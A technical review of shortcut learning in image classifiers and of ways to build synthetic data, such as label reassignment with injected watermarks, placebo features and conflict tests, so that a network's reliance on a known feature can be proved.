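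In one experiment, Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph into a single picture, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. GoogLeNet could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. Yet all four architectures trained on the joined pictures relied entirely on the digits. Replacing the photographs at random had almost no effect on the networks' outputs, but they could no longer tell the classes apart when the digits were randomly replaced.

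The digits may have been slightly more predictive than the photographs as well as simpler. Another of their experiments rules out that explanation by using a simple feature that was right only 95% of the time, alongside several seven-band features that were each right 100% of the time. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the seven-band features and scored 100%. Adding the simple feature lowered the score on test data to about 95%, even though the seven-band features were still there. Randomising the simple feature reduced this to 50%.

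Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) also found colour to be an easy feature. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, they made several features equally predictive and found that networks leaned towards simple ones such as colour. They defined simplicity differently, by the length of a feature's shortest description, and found that many more settings of the weights rely on simple features than on complex ones.

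Researchers have not settled on one definition of a simple feature. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists several others, including features with low spatial frequency and features that small models can learn. Paren expects the definitions to agree in most practical cases, but an experimenter can't use them to determine whether a faint logo is simpler than a dog's ear.

### Varying predictivity and availability separately

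In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann and colleagues generated data in which they could vary a feature's predictivity and availability independently.

Each example starts with two numbers, z_s and z_c, which tend to be positive in one class and negative in the other. The further apart the class averages, the more predictive the number. The researchers then turn the pair into an input of 100 numbers:

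x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions, and α_s and α_c are amplification factors. Doubling α_s makes the first feature twice as strong in the input without changing how well it predicts the label, much as raising a watermark's contrast would. In most experiments, z_s, called the shortcut feature, was more available and less predictive than z_c, called the core feature. The predictivity of z_c was fixed at 0.9.

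Even an ideal classifier may make some use of the shortcut feature, so the researchers measured how much further a network went. They tested it on 900 combinations of z_s and z_c, evenly spread over positive and negative values. If a_s is the share of answers that match the sign of the shortcut feature, and a_c the share that match the core feature, their measure amounts to:

reliance = |2a_s − 1| − |2a_c − 1|

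shortcut bias = network's reliance − ideal classifier's reliance

A network that follows only the shortcut feature has a_s = 1 and a_c = 0.5, so its reliance is +1. A network that follows only the core feature has a reliance of −1.

When the features were equally predictive, the networks favoured the more available one. If that feature was amplified enough, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. One of the networks had a shortcut bias of 0.53, about a quarter of the distance between using only the core feature and using only the shortcut feature. When the shortcut feature had a predictivity of 0.85 and was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, deeper networks had a larger bias. Networks without nonlinear units had little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias.

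Hermann and colleagues then made pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours showed the values of z_s and z_c. They trained ResNet-18 on pictures in which the circle covered up to five times as many pixels as the square. When the shapes were equally predictive, the bias towards the circle grew with its size. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even when the square was more predictive.

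Size also mattered in photographs. The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, so researchers can control how often the bird and the background match. When Hermann and colleagues kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and enlarged the bird, networks classified more birds correctly on mismatched backgrounds. Blanking out parts of the background or removing its colour had the same effect. These changes all made the background less available, though blanking out parts of it may also have made it less predictive.

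### The neural tangent kernel account

Training changes a network's weights in small steps, and a step that improves the output for one picture also shifts the output for others. The neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′), measures how much a small correction for picture x changes the output for picture x′.

The kernel is simplest in a linear network, which only scales and adds its inputs. For two pictures, it is proportional to the sum of the products of their corresponding pixel values. Suppose black pixels count as 0 and white pixels as 1, and half of the pictures have a white patch in an otherwise black corner. A patch w pixels wide then adds w² to the sum for every pair of patched pictures, which is 1 for a single pixel and 49 for a patch seven pixels wide. Correcting the network's output for one patched picture therefore changes its output for the others more when the patch is large.

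The values of K for every pair of training pictures form a square table, which can be split into patterns called eigenvectors, each with a number called its eigenvalue. For a very wide network that learns by reducing its squared error, the error remaining on pattern i after time t is proportional to e^(−ηλ_i t), where η is the learning rate and λ_i is the eigenvalue. If ηλ is 1 for one pattern and 0.1 for another, then by t = 3, 5% of the original error remains on the first pattern and 74% on the second.

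*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* explains shortcuts in this way. When most training pictures share a shortcut feature, the patterns tied to it tend to have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them early. For linear networks, the paper also proves that these patterns can keep more influence after training ends, provided that the pictures within each group vary enough. Its measure of availability uses the label that a feature alone would give each picture, +1 or −1. If g is the list of these labels, then:

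availability = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖)

The numerator is large when corrections carry over mainly between pictures that the feature labels the same way. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the overall size of g and K.

In the patch-size experiment, a network with one hidden layer had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. The researchers put a patch 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels wide in the corner of 95% of the low digits and 5% of the high ones. They found that larger patches were more available, but did not report how much the finished network relied on each size. With the 3-pixel patch, the label indicated by the patch was more available than the true label, but it matched the network's test answers better only early in training, before the network had learned a good deal about the digits themselves.

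Hermann and colleagues used the same kernel to derive a trade-off between predictivity and availability. They compared linear networks with networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. In a linear network, amplification makes no difference to which feature has more influence. In a ReLU network, the feature with the larger product aμ has more influence, where a is its amplification and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. Against a core feature of predictivity 0.9, the formula gives these thresholds:

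| Predictivity of the shortcut feature | μ | Amplification, relative to the core feature, above which the shortcut has more influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.0 |
| 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.52 | 2.4 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 5.1 |

The thresholds illustrate the trade-off but shouldn't be applied to photographs. The theorem covers only two-layer networks and gives the direction of the bias, not its size. It also assumes that the examples of each class lie close together, which *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* criticises as unrealistic.

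The kernel measure can also predict the wrong feature. In one test, the researchers shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained a ResNet-18 from random weights. By this measure, the background label was less available than the true label, but the trained network's answers were closer to the background label. The network at first classified every picture as a land bird, and the true label looked easy to learn because it agreed with that answer 78% of the time. A dataset with equal numbers of each class would avoid this particular mistake.

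### When a single pixel takes over

So far the worry has been that a network will ignore an injected feature. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, found the opposite. They enlarged the photographs in CIFAR-10 to 224 by 224 pixels and added one of three features:

- black and white specks, whose density depended on the class;
- noise that raised or lowered the brightness of the whole picture by an amount that depended on the class;
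- a single changed pixel, whose approximate position and colour depended on the class.

They took VGG-16 and ResNet-101 networks pretrained on ImageNet, trained them further, and tested them on three sets of pictures. One set had the same additions as in training, another had the additions of a different class, and the third had none.

With the same additions, both networks were almost perfectly accurate. When the specks or the pixel came from another class, accuracy fell to chance or below because the networks named the class that matched the addition. Without any addition, accuracy was close to chance in most cases. ResNet-101 did somewhat better without the pixel than VGG-16, so it may still have used other features of the photographs, but both networks largely relied on one pixel out of 50,176 instead of the objects.

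Training a network on the objects first did not prevent it from relying on the pixel. Malhotra and colleagues trained VGG-16 on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures until its accuracy was almost 90%, then continued training with the pixel added. Accuracy fell to 0% when the pixel came from another class and to nearly chance when there was no pixel. In another experiment, they added the pixel to only three of the ten classes. The network learned to recognise the other seven from the photographs, with almost 90% accuracy, but still depended on the pixel for the three classes that had it.

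This result is a reason not to forecast from a feature's size alone. A single pixel is the smallest possible feature, and the kernel experiment would rank it below any larger patch. But the pixel predicted the class almost perfectly, while VGG-16 reached only about 90% accuracy from the photographs alone. When Malhotra and colleagues added the pixel to only 90% of the training pictures, accuracy on pictures without it was about 70%. This accuracy rose as they made the pixel rarer, but when 70% of the training pictures had the pixel, it was still below that of a network that had never seen the pixel.

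The researchers also replaced VGG-16's first layer with fixed filters modelled on cells in the visual cortex. These filters respond to edges and bars of a certain width and weaken finer detail. The network then relied far less on the specks and the pixel, but its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures fell from about 95% to about 70%. The fine detail that the filters weakened had probably helped the network classify those pictures.

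### Making a forecast and knowing its limits

Before training, an experimenter can apply Hermann and Lampinen's decoding method to the network and pictures they plan to use. This requires a small set of pictures in which the injected feature and each alternative vary independently. If the logo appears only on dogs, a decoder that seems to detect the logo may be detecting the dogs. Every decoder should also choose among the same number of options, since 60% accuracy is close to chance with two options but far above it with ten.

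The decoder should read from the weights from which training will actually start. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* compares two copies of ResNet-18 trained to tell dogs from cats when 95% of the cats and only 5% of the dogs were dark. The copy that started from random weights relied mainly on colour. The copy already trained on ImageNet, which contains many dogs and cats, relied more on the animals themselves. *Representation biases* (2025) reports a similar effect on what networks encode. Training on the harder feature first narrowed the gap between it and the easier one. The single-pixel experiments show that prior training may not be enough to prevent reliance on an injected feature that predicts the label almost perfectly.

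It also helps to repeat the measurement with the injected feature at several sizes and contrasts. If a decoder can barely detect a faint logo but easily names the background, the network will probably favour the background, and the experimenter can enlarge the logo or raise its contrast. If the logo is easy to decode at every size, the greater danger is that it will keep the network from learning the other features the experimenter wants it to learn. Short training runs at each size, with several sets of random starting weights, give a better forecast than decoding alone because they also reflect predictivity and the training procedure.

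In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on coloured digits. The networks learned colour quickly, and the digit became the dominant feature later. Adding random noise to the pictures increased the bias towards colour, while using smaller batches (the groups of pictures used to compute each weight update) reduced it. A decoder applied to the starting weights cannot account for batch size.

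The type of network also matters, so a forecast for one type may not hold for another. Paren compared Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with simpler fully connected networks on artificial features of controlled difficulty. The Transformers coped better with features that were sometimes wrong but had more trouble learning complex ones, even with plenty of data. They were also much larger and had different training settings, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference.

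Human judgement is a poor substitute for these measurements. *Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022) found that people learning to classify unfamiliar objects relied on shape and overlooked many other features, even ones that predicted the class better. An experimenter looking through the training pictures may miss an alternative feature in the same way, so the list of alternatives is probably incomplete. Even a careful forecast is therefore a guess that the experimenter has to test on the trained network.

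## Designing the training data so that the injected feature must be used

An experimenter who controls the training data can sometimes arrange the pictures and labels so that no network can reach high accuracy without the injected feature. Many experiments don't do this. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, lists 50 works that use synthetic datasets to judge whether explanations are correct. The review notes that this method works when the data encode exactly one rationale for the label, which adding a feature does not ensure by itself.

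### Designs that only tie the feature to the label

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) needed networks for which they already knew the correct answer to test TCAV, their method for measuring how much a concept such as stripes affects a network's output. They wrote a caption at the bottom of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and replaced the correct caption with a random word, such as "rabbit", on a fraction p of the pictures, called the noise level. At p = 0, every picture of a cab carried the word "cab". They trained four networks, each at a different noise level.

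A network trained with perfect captions could have learned to read three words and ignore the photographs. To check, the researchers tested the networks on pictures without captions. They concluded that all four networks classified cabs more by the image than by the caption, even when the training captions had always been right. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, so the networks trained on more reliable captions depended on them more. A single network can therefore rely on an injected feature for one class and hardly use it for another.

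High accuracy without captions shows that the image is enough for the network to recognise a cab, but not that the network ignores the caption. A network that answered "cab" to either a photograph of a cab or the word "cab" would also be accurate without captions. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues describe their result as an approximate ground truth, which is fair. To show that the caption has no effect, they would also have had to change the captions while keeping the photographs the same.

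Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, ran the opposite check, keeping the injected feature and removing the original one. They placed birds against skies and dogs against a bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. The network was 97% accurate on skies and forests with no animals. They concluded that it had learned to associate the background with the label, which is sound because its answer changed when only the background changed.

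But a test on empty backgrounds cannot show that the network ignores animals, so it does not justify their assumption that a correct saliency map gives no relevance to the animal. Zhou and colleagues found that their own network did well on the animals alone. They also point out that cutting a dog out of the background leaves a dog-shaped hole, so a saliency map that highlights everything except the dog could mean that the network uses the dog's outline.

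Zhou and colleagues make a similar objection to an experiment in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019). Yang and Kim trained networks to classify ten kinds of scene and pasted a dog into every picture of a bamboo forest. In one version of the data, only the bamboo forests had dogs. In others, two or more kinds of scene had them, up to all ten. Zhou and colleagues object that a network could always classify such pictures by the scene and ignore the dog.

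That is true, but Yang and Kim made a weaker claim than the objection suggests. They say that nobody knows exactly how important a feature is to a network, and claim only that the dog should matter more to a network trained with dogs in few kinds of scene than to one trained with dogs in many. They also checked this by removing the dog from the bamboo forests:

| Kinds of scene with a dog | Accuracy with the dog | Accuracy without the dog |
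|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 78% |
| 2 | 98% | 77% |
| 3 | 96% | 81% |
| 4 | 95% | 75% |
| 5 | 96% | 78% |
| 6 | 95% | 81% |
| 7 | 92% | 93% |
| 8 | 93% | 93% |
| 9 | 92% | 93% |
| 10 | 95% | 93% |

When only the bamboo forests had dogs, a dog was a perfect sign of a bamboo forest, but the network still recognised 78% of the forests without it. This 19-point loss means the dog decided the answer for at least 19% of the pictures, so the network used it, though far less than its predictivity might suggest. The figures support Yang and Kim's ordering only roughly, because the loss stays between 14 and 21 points when one to six kinds of scene have dogs, then almost disappears. Each figure also comes from only about 100 test pictures, so differences of a few points mean little.

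In a much smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues found a network that used the objects at the edge of the picture. The training set was two pictures. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge, and the other had a circle in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The researchers intended both objects in each picture to be relevant. After the network had learned to label the two pictures correctly, they split each into one picture with only the central object and one with only the edge object. The network labelled both edge pictures correctly but scored 50% on the central ones, so it had given both central pictures the same label.

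Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network completely ignored the central objects. Swapping those objects while leaving the edge objects in place would have tested this more directly, since an object that can't decide the answer alone might still affect it in combination with others. The experiment also used only two training pictures, so it can't show how often networks ignore a feature.

In experiments on tabular data, too, a network may not learn what the designer intended. *XAI-Units* (2025) warns that the correct explanation computed from synthetic data need not match what an imperfectly trained model does. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* likewise criticises several earlier benchmarks for defining the correct explanation independently of the model.

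### Making the alternatives useless

One remedy is to stop the alternative features from predicting the label. In another part of their work, Yang and Kim did this by pasting ten kinds of object into ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 pictures for every pairing. Each object appeared equally often in each scene, so the scene did not help predict the object. A network trained to name the object was 91.1% accurate. On the same scenes without the objects, its accuracy was 9.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

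*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to simpler objects. The researchers drew circles, squares and triangles, some filled and some empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Colour, size, rotation and position varied at random, and the backgrounds for all six classes came from the same collection. The test backgrounds were new to the networks. All the networks reached about 99% accuracy, and the researchers infer that the networks classified the images by shape and not by background.

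The inference is much stronger here than in the caption experiment, because the background does not predict the class. It still doesn't show which part of the shape the network uses. Zhang and colleagues note that a network could recognise a square by its straight edges or by its corners alone. A saliency map that highlighted only the corners might then be right, even though the experimenters marked the whole shape as the correct answer.

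An experimenter can go further and specify the rule that the network should learn. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, generated small black pictures containing a letter A, a letter B or no letter, with or without a large box, and with or without a small box, for a total of 12 combinations. In one version, the label was 1 only if both boxes were present, and the letter was irrelevant. A network trained on all 12 combinations was almost perfectly accurate on new pictures of each.

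Unlike the X-ray data, these data include pictures with one feature but not the other, so a network that had learned "large box OR small box" would misclassify some of them. But the method requires the experimenter to list the features and produce every combination. Each added present-or-absent feature doubles the number of combinations.

Photographs have too many features for us to be sure which ones a network uses. Serena Booth, one of Zhou's co-authors, told MIT News that a network might classify pictures by something people cannot perceive, such as their resolution (*How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?*).

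### Label reassignment

Zhou and colleagues get around this problem by changing the labels. Since every feature already in the photographs predicts the old labels, known or unknown, randomly changing those labels weakens all of these features at once. For a task with two classes, the method has three steps:

1. Choose a probability r. For each picture, keep the original label with probability r and switch it to the other class otherwise.
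2. Inject the feature according to the new label, for example by adding a watermark to every picture whose new label is positive.
3. Train a network on the new labels and test it on unseen pictures treated in the same way.

The experimenter adds the watermark after changing the labels, because a watermark added earlier would match the new labels no more often than the original features do.

Suppose there are 500 photographs of common terns and 500 of Forster's terns, two similar seabirds, and r is 0.6. On average, the result is:

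| Bird in the photograph | New label | Watermark | Number of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common tern | Common tern | Yes | 300 |
| Common tern | Forster's tern | No | 200 |
| Forster's tern | Common tern | Yes | 200 |
| Forster's tern | Forster's tern | No | 300 |

A network that identifies every bird correctly but ignores the watermark gets 600 of the 1,000 new labels right, while one that goes by the watermark gets them all right. The difference comes from the 400 switched pictures, in which the bird and the watermark correspond to different labels. These pictures supply the two combinations missing from the X-ray data, (1,0) and (0,1), so only the rule "watermark" fits all four rows.

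No other use of the original photograph can beat the 600. Once someone has seen the photograph, the new label is still uncertain: it matches the old one with probability r and differs with probability 1 − r. Whichever label they guess, they are right with one of those two probabilities. The accuracy of any network that does not use the watermark is therefore at most

p\* = max(r, 1 − r).

The maximum is there because a low r also leaves information about the labels in the photographs. If r is 0.1, a network can identify the bird, give the opposite answer and be right 90% of the time. The labels are least predictable at r = 0.5, where the original photograph gives no information about the new label.

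With more than two classes, the experimenter sets a probability for every change from one label to another, and p\* is the largest of these probabilities. If there are ten classes and every new label is equally likely whatever the old one was, p\* is 0.1.

### Ruling out luck

The limit p\* applies to average accuracy over many pictures. On a small test set, a network that ignores the watermark might score higher because the random labels happen to favour it. Zhou and colleagues use the binomial distribution to calculate how likely this is. For a network that gets k of N test pictures right, the probability of doing at least that well without the feature is at most

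P = Σ C(N, n) (p\*)ⁿ (1 − p\*)^(N−n), summed from n = k to N,

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n pictures out of N.

When r is 0.6, a network that doesn't use the watermark can get at most 120 of 200 pictures right on average. Its chance of getting 150 or more right, found by adding up the binomial terms from 150 to 200, is at most about 0.0000059, or six in a million. If a network gets 150 right, luck is not a plausible explanation, so it must be using the watermark.

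The test needs pictures that were not used in training. A large network can memorise which training pictures have switched labels, so high training accuracy doesn't show that it uses the injected feature. The experimenter should also not use the test pictures to choose among networks. If they train 100 networks and report only the best, the chance that at least one reaches 150 by luck could be up to 100 times as high as for a single network. In this example the chance would still be at most about 0.06%, but the increase would matter for a result closer to the limit.

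### How many answers depend on the feature

The binomial test can show that a network uses the watermark at all, but a network can pass it while using the watermark for only a small share of pictures. With r at 0.6, 132 correct answers out of 200 would be enough for significance at the 5% level. A simple argument, new to this report, gives a minimum for the share of pictures on which the watermark matters.

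Imagine two versions of each photograph, one with the watermark and one without. Let q be the share of photographs for which the network gives the two versions different labels. For these photographs, its accuracy can be at most 100%. For the rest, it gives the same answer whether or not the watermark is there, so the answer depends only on the original photograph, and the accuracy is at most p\*. If a is the network's overall accuracy, then

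a ≤ q + (1 − q)p\*

and therefore

q ≥ (a − p\*) / (1 − p\*).

If the network answers 150 out of 200 correctly, a is 0.75, so q is at least 0.15 / 0.4 = 0.375. The watermark therefore decides the answer for at least 37.5% of photographs. This calculation assumes the network's true accuracy is 75%, but that figure is an estimate from 200 pictures. If the true accuracy were 70%, which is near the low end of the range consistent with this result, the minimum would be 25%.

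The tern example shows that the true share can be as low as this minimum. Suppose a network answers "common tern" if it detects either a common tern or a watermark. It gets three of the table's four rows right, or 800 pictures out of 1,000, so the formula gives a minimum of (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.4 = 0.5. The true share is also 0.5, because the watermark changes the network's answer only for Forster's terns, which are in half of the photographs. The network labels common terns correctly with or without a watermark.

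The choice of r determines how much a given accuracy proves. For a network with 95% accuracy, the minimum is:

| r | Best accuracy without the feature | Minimum share of pictures on which the feature decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 87.5% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% |

Zhou and colleagues trained networks at all six of these values, with several kinds of injected feature, and report accuracies above 95% throughout. Accuracy that high proves heavy reliance on the feature at r = 0.5 but proves nothing at r = 1, where every picture keeps its label. For a network with perfect accuracy, the minimum would be 100% at any r from 0.5 up to, but not including, 1, because even a few switched labels force a network to follow the watermark to get everything right. But small shortfalls in accuracy weaken the conclusion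 much more when r is high.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The proof shows only that the network uses something the experimenter's editing added to the pictures, and the editing may add more than the intended mark. Suppose a program adds the watermark and re-saves those pictures with stronger compression, but leaves the others unchanged. Traces of compression then predict the new label as well as the watermark does, and the network could reach 100% accuracy from those traces without using the watermark. Running every picture through the same program, whether or not it receives a watermark, removes this difference.

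A network can also use the absence of a mark as a signal. In their main bird experiments, Zhou and colleagues edited only the pictures with a positive label. A network can then answer "negative" because a place where a watermark would be is blank, and a saliency map that highlights the blank area would be correct. Using a different mark for each class does not avoid the problem. If positive pictures have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a network can look only at the top and answer "negative" if it finds no watermark there. High accuracy proves that the network uses at least one of the two areas, but does not show whether it uses the top, the bottom or both.

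For this reason, Zhou and colleagues treat every area that any of the edits could change as a single region, and expect a saliency map to highlight something within it. They criticise Adebayo and colleagues, and Yang and Kim, for considering only the area changed for the given class. To find out which mark matters, an experimenter has to change each one separately and observe how the trained network's output changes.

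Label reassignment also doesn't ensure that a network will learn the injected feature, only that it can't score above p\* on average without it. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to tell similar bird species apart, with r at 0.5 and injected features that included watermarks, blurred edges, a darker centre, and stripes of noise or shifted colour. Seventy of the networks exceeded 95% test accuracy, and the researchers then analysed those networks' saliency maps.

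Leaving out the other 30 networks is reasonable for testing saliency maps on networks known to use the feature, but it would be misleading in a study of how often networks learn an injected feature. A network that misses the 95% cutoff may still have used the feature. For example, with r at 0.5, a network with 80% accuracy must depend on the feature for at least 60% of the pictures.

### Comparison networks and placebo features

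Researchers can check the design by training a comparison network on the reassigned labels without the injected feature, keeping all other conditions the same. Its accuracy on unseen pictures should not exceed p\* by more than chance would explain. If it does, something other than the injected feature predicts the new labels. For example, copies of the same photograph, with the same new label, may be in both the training and test sets.

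An experimenter could also train another network with a placebo feature, which resembles the injected feature but has no relation to the label. For example, the experimenter could add the same watermark to a random half of the pictures. This alters the photographs in the same way as the real feature, but the network can't use the watermark to predict the label. The comparison is needed because altering pictures can improve a network simply by making them more varied, as the experiments with edge maps and stylized photographs showed.

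Zhou and colleagues suggest a white border on randomly selected pictures as an example of such a feature. They also built a placebo into a text experiment with randomly labeled beer reviews. In the first half of each review, they changed every article to "the" or "a" depending on the label. In the second half, they changed every article to one of these words at random. In a second dataset, they reversed the halves. The networks were more than 97% accurate on both datasets. The placebo consisted of the same words as the real feature and differed only in its position and in being unrelated to the label.

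High accuracy also limits how much a network can depend on a placebo. Let s be the share of inputs for which changing the placebo changes the answer. If the placebo has two equally likely versions, at most one version gives the right answer for each of these inputs, so the network gets at least half of them wrong. Its error rate, 1 − a, is therefore at least s/2, so s is at most 2(1 − a). At 97% accuracy, the random articles, if equally likely, can decide the answer for at most 6% of reviews. By the earlier formula, the articles that follow the label decide it for at least 94%. The limit on s is again derived here.

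A placebo can still affect a network slightly, so some researchers check it input by input. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) inserted irrelevant words into a language model's input and kept only the cases in which the output stayed the same. This gives better evidence than random assignment that the words had no effect in those cases. But it discards every case in which the placebo had an effect, so it can't be used to estimate how often placebos matter.

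It may seem that comparison networks make label reassignment unnecessary. The experimenter could keep the original labels, train one network with the watermark and one without, and see whether the watermark improves accuracy. Suppose a network identifies 95% of the terns correctly from the original photographs. The accuracies to expect are:

| Training pictures | Original labels | Labels reassigned with r = 0.6 |
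|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 95% | 59% |
| Placebo watermark | About 95% | About 59% |
| Watermark that follows the label | 95% to 100% | 59% to 100% |

The network identifies 95% of the birds correctly. Its answers match the reassigned labels for 60% of those birds and for 40% of the remaining 5%, which gives an overall accuracy of 59%. Learning the watermark can therefore raise accuracy by up to 41 points with the reassigned labels, compared with only 5 points with the original labels.

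A small gain is hard to distinguish from differences between training runs, and a network that shows no gain may still use the watermark. The network might identify 95% of the birds from the watermark alone and learn nothing about terns, just as the networks trained on digits joined to photographs relied entirely on the digits. Even a clear gain is not conclusive, because 95% is only what one network achieved without the watermark, not a limit for every network, as p\* is.

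But the proof from reassigned labels applies only to the network trained on them. At r = 0.5, learning about terns doesn't help that network predict the labels, so nobody would use it to identify terns. If a network is trained on the original labels with the same watermark, the birds themselves predict the labels well, and the network may not use the watermark at all. Label reassignment therefore suits experimenters who need a network with a known dependence, for example to test an interpretability method. It can't show whether a network trained on true labels, such as a diagnostic network that a hospital already uses, depends on a given feature. To find that out, an experimenter has to change the network's inputs and observe its outputs.

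## Testing the trained network with features in conflict

The conflict test that Geirhos and colleagues designed for shape and texture also works for any other pair of features that an experimenter can edit separately.

### How to run the test

Suppose a network has learned to name ten kinds of animal from photographs in which each kind had its own logo. The experimenter takes new photographs without logos and makes two versions of each, one with the animal's own logo and one with a different animal's logo at the same size, position and contrast. If a photograph of a dog has the horse logo, the answer "horse" matches the logo, "dog" matches the animal, and any other answer matches neither.

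Only the logo differs between the two versions, so if the network's answer changes, the network uses the logo. The version with the right logo also shows how often the network makes mistakes when the features agree. Without that error rate, ordinary mistakes can look like an effect of the conflict.

Each logo should appear equally often on every other kind of animal. Otherwise, a network that tends to answer "horse" when it is unsure may seem to follow the horse's logo. Kim and colleagues note that the 2018 pictures covered only 1,280 of the 7,680 possible pairings of source pictures and used some sources more often than others.

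When a task has only two classes, the experimenter should count the results for each class separately. Suppose every dog in the training data had a logo and no cat did. To put the features in conflict, the experimenter has to remove the logo from the dogs and add it to the cats. A network that answers "dog" whenever it detects a dog or a logo will then answer "dog" for every image, which matches the animal in the dog images and the logo in the cat images. If the two groups are pooled, the answers match each feature 50% of the time, and the network seems to favor neither. Random guessing would also give 50%, because with only two labels every answer matches one feature or the other.

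### How much of the picture each feature fills

In a 2018 picture, style transfer covered the whole image with elephant-skin texture, including the background, while the cat's outline took up only part of it. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) examined whether this imbalance favoured texture.

The researchers began with artificial pictures that combined ten features: three shapes, three textures and four colours. Each training class had its own pair of features, and the test pictures combined features from different classes. ResNet-18 networks more often chose the class whose feature covered more pixels. When the researchers made the large features small and the small ones large, the order of preference reversed. When they matched the pixel counts, they found no strong preference for shape, texture or colour.

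Pixel count can't be the whole explanation, since a network can rely on a single pixel over the rest of a photograph. Wolff and Wolff argue that variation also matters, because a feature that looks different from picture to picture is harder to learn. They added a pixel to pictures of handwritten digits to mark each digit's class. A network trained on the full range of digits could not classify digits without the pixel. When they trained it only on digits close to the average for their class, it classified ordinary digits fairly accurately. They propose that preference equals signal minus noise, but this rule doesn't specify how many pixels offset a given amount of variation, so it can't predict whether a network will rely on a given logo.

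They then edited the 2018 pictures and tested an ordinary ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on them, without retraining it. The shares of answers below are calculated from the shape bias they report and the share of pictures on which the network gave either the shape or the texture answer.

| Change to the pictures | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 14% | 52% | 34% |
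| Landscape as background | 55.2% | 32% | 26% | 41% |
| White background | 66.3% | 44% | 22% | 34% |
| White background, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 50% | 7% | 43% |
| White background, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 38% | 5% | 57% |

Texture preference rose linearly as the researchers gradually restored the original background, and it also rose linearly with the size of an object on a white background. They attribute the effect of size to geometry. Halving an object's width and height halves the length of its outline but cuts its surface area to a quarter.

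A white background also makes the outline stand out more, so the researchers changed two things at once. In the landscape version, the outlines have no plain white around them, but shape bias still rose to 55%, so the texture around the object probably accounted for much of the original result.

The size of the effect depends on the network. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, faded the background to white in steps. They adapted a test in which young children see an object and decide whether another with the same shape or another with the same texture is the same kind of thing. For networks, they compared late-layer activations to find which of the two pictures was more similar to the first. This measures what a network encodes rather than what it answers, but scoring the answers of the label-trained networks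 gave a very similar pattern.

On the original pictures, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 matched by shape only 2% of the time. On a white background, it matched by shape slightly more than half the time. Several other networks, including CLIP, reached 70% to 80%, and a ResNet-50 trained without labels reached almost 100%. Even an untrained ResNet-50 had a fairly strong shape bias, perhaps because the matching shapes were in exactly the same place, so their pixels overlapped. When the researchers moved the objects to random positions, all the networks still favoured shape. With unfamiliar shapes and textures, this preference was weaker, and some networks favoured texture when the objects were large.

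Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, repeated the masking with 86 networks and found consistent, substantial increases in shape bias. The claim that ImageNet-trained networks prefer texture should therefore specify how much of the picture the texture fills. But the background alone can't explain the difference between networks and people, because people mostly chose shape on the original pictures.

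Tests of newer models are similarly unequal. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven models with a line drawing of a cat that had the word "DOG" written over it. Asked to name the animal they saw, six of the models answered "Dog" in all 50 trials, in both English and Chinese. The researchers acknowledge that a line drawing has little visual detail and that a photograph might give a different result. Repeating the test with one picture also measures only how consistent the models' answers are for that picture, not whether they would follow the written word on others.

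### Texture that contains shape, and icons that suggest it

A conflict test also assumes that each feature is free of the others. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues object that the textures in the 2018 pictures also carried colour and pieces of outline. For example, a network that answers "clock" to the texture made from crowded clocks may have recognised the shape of a small clock face, but the test counts this as a texture answer.

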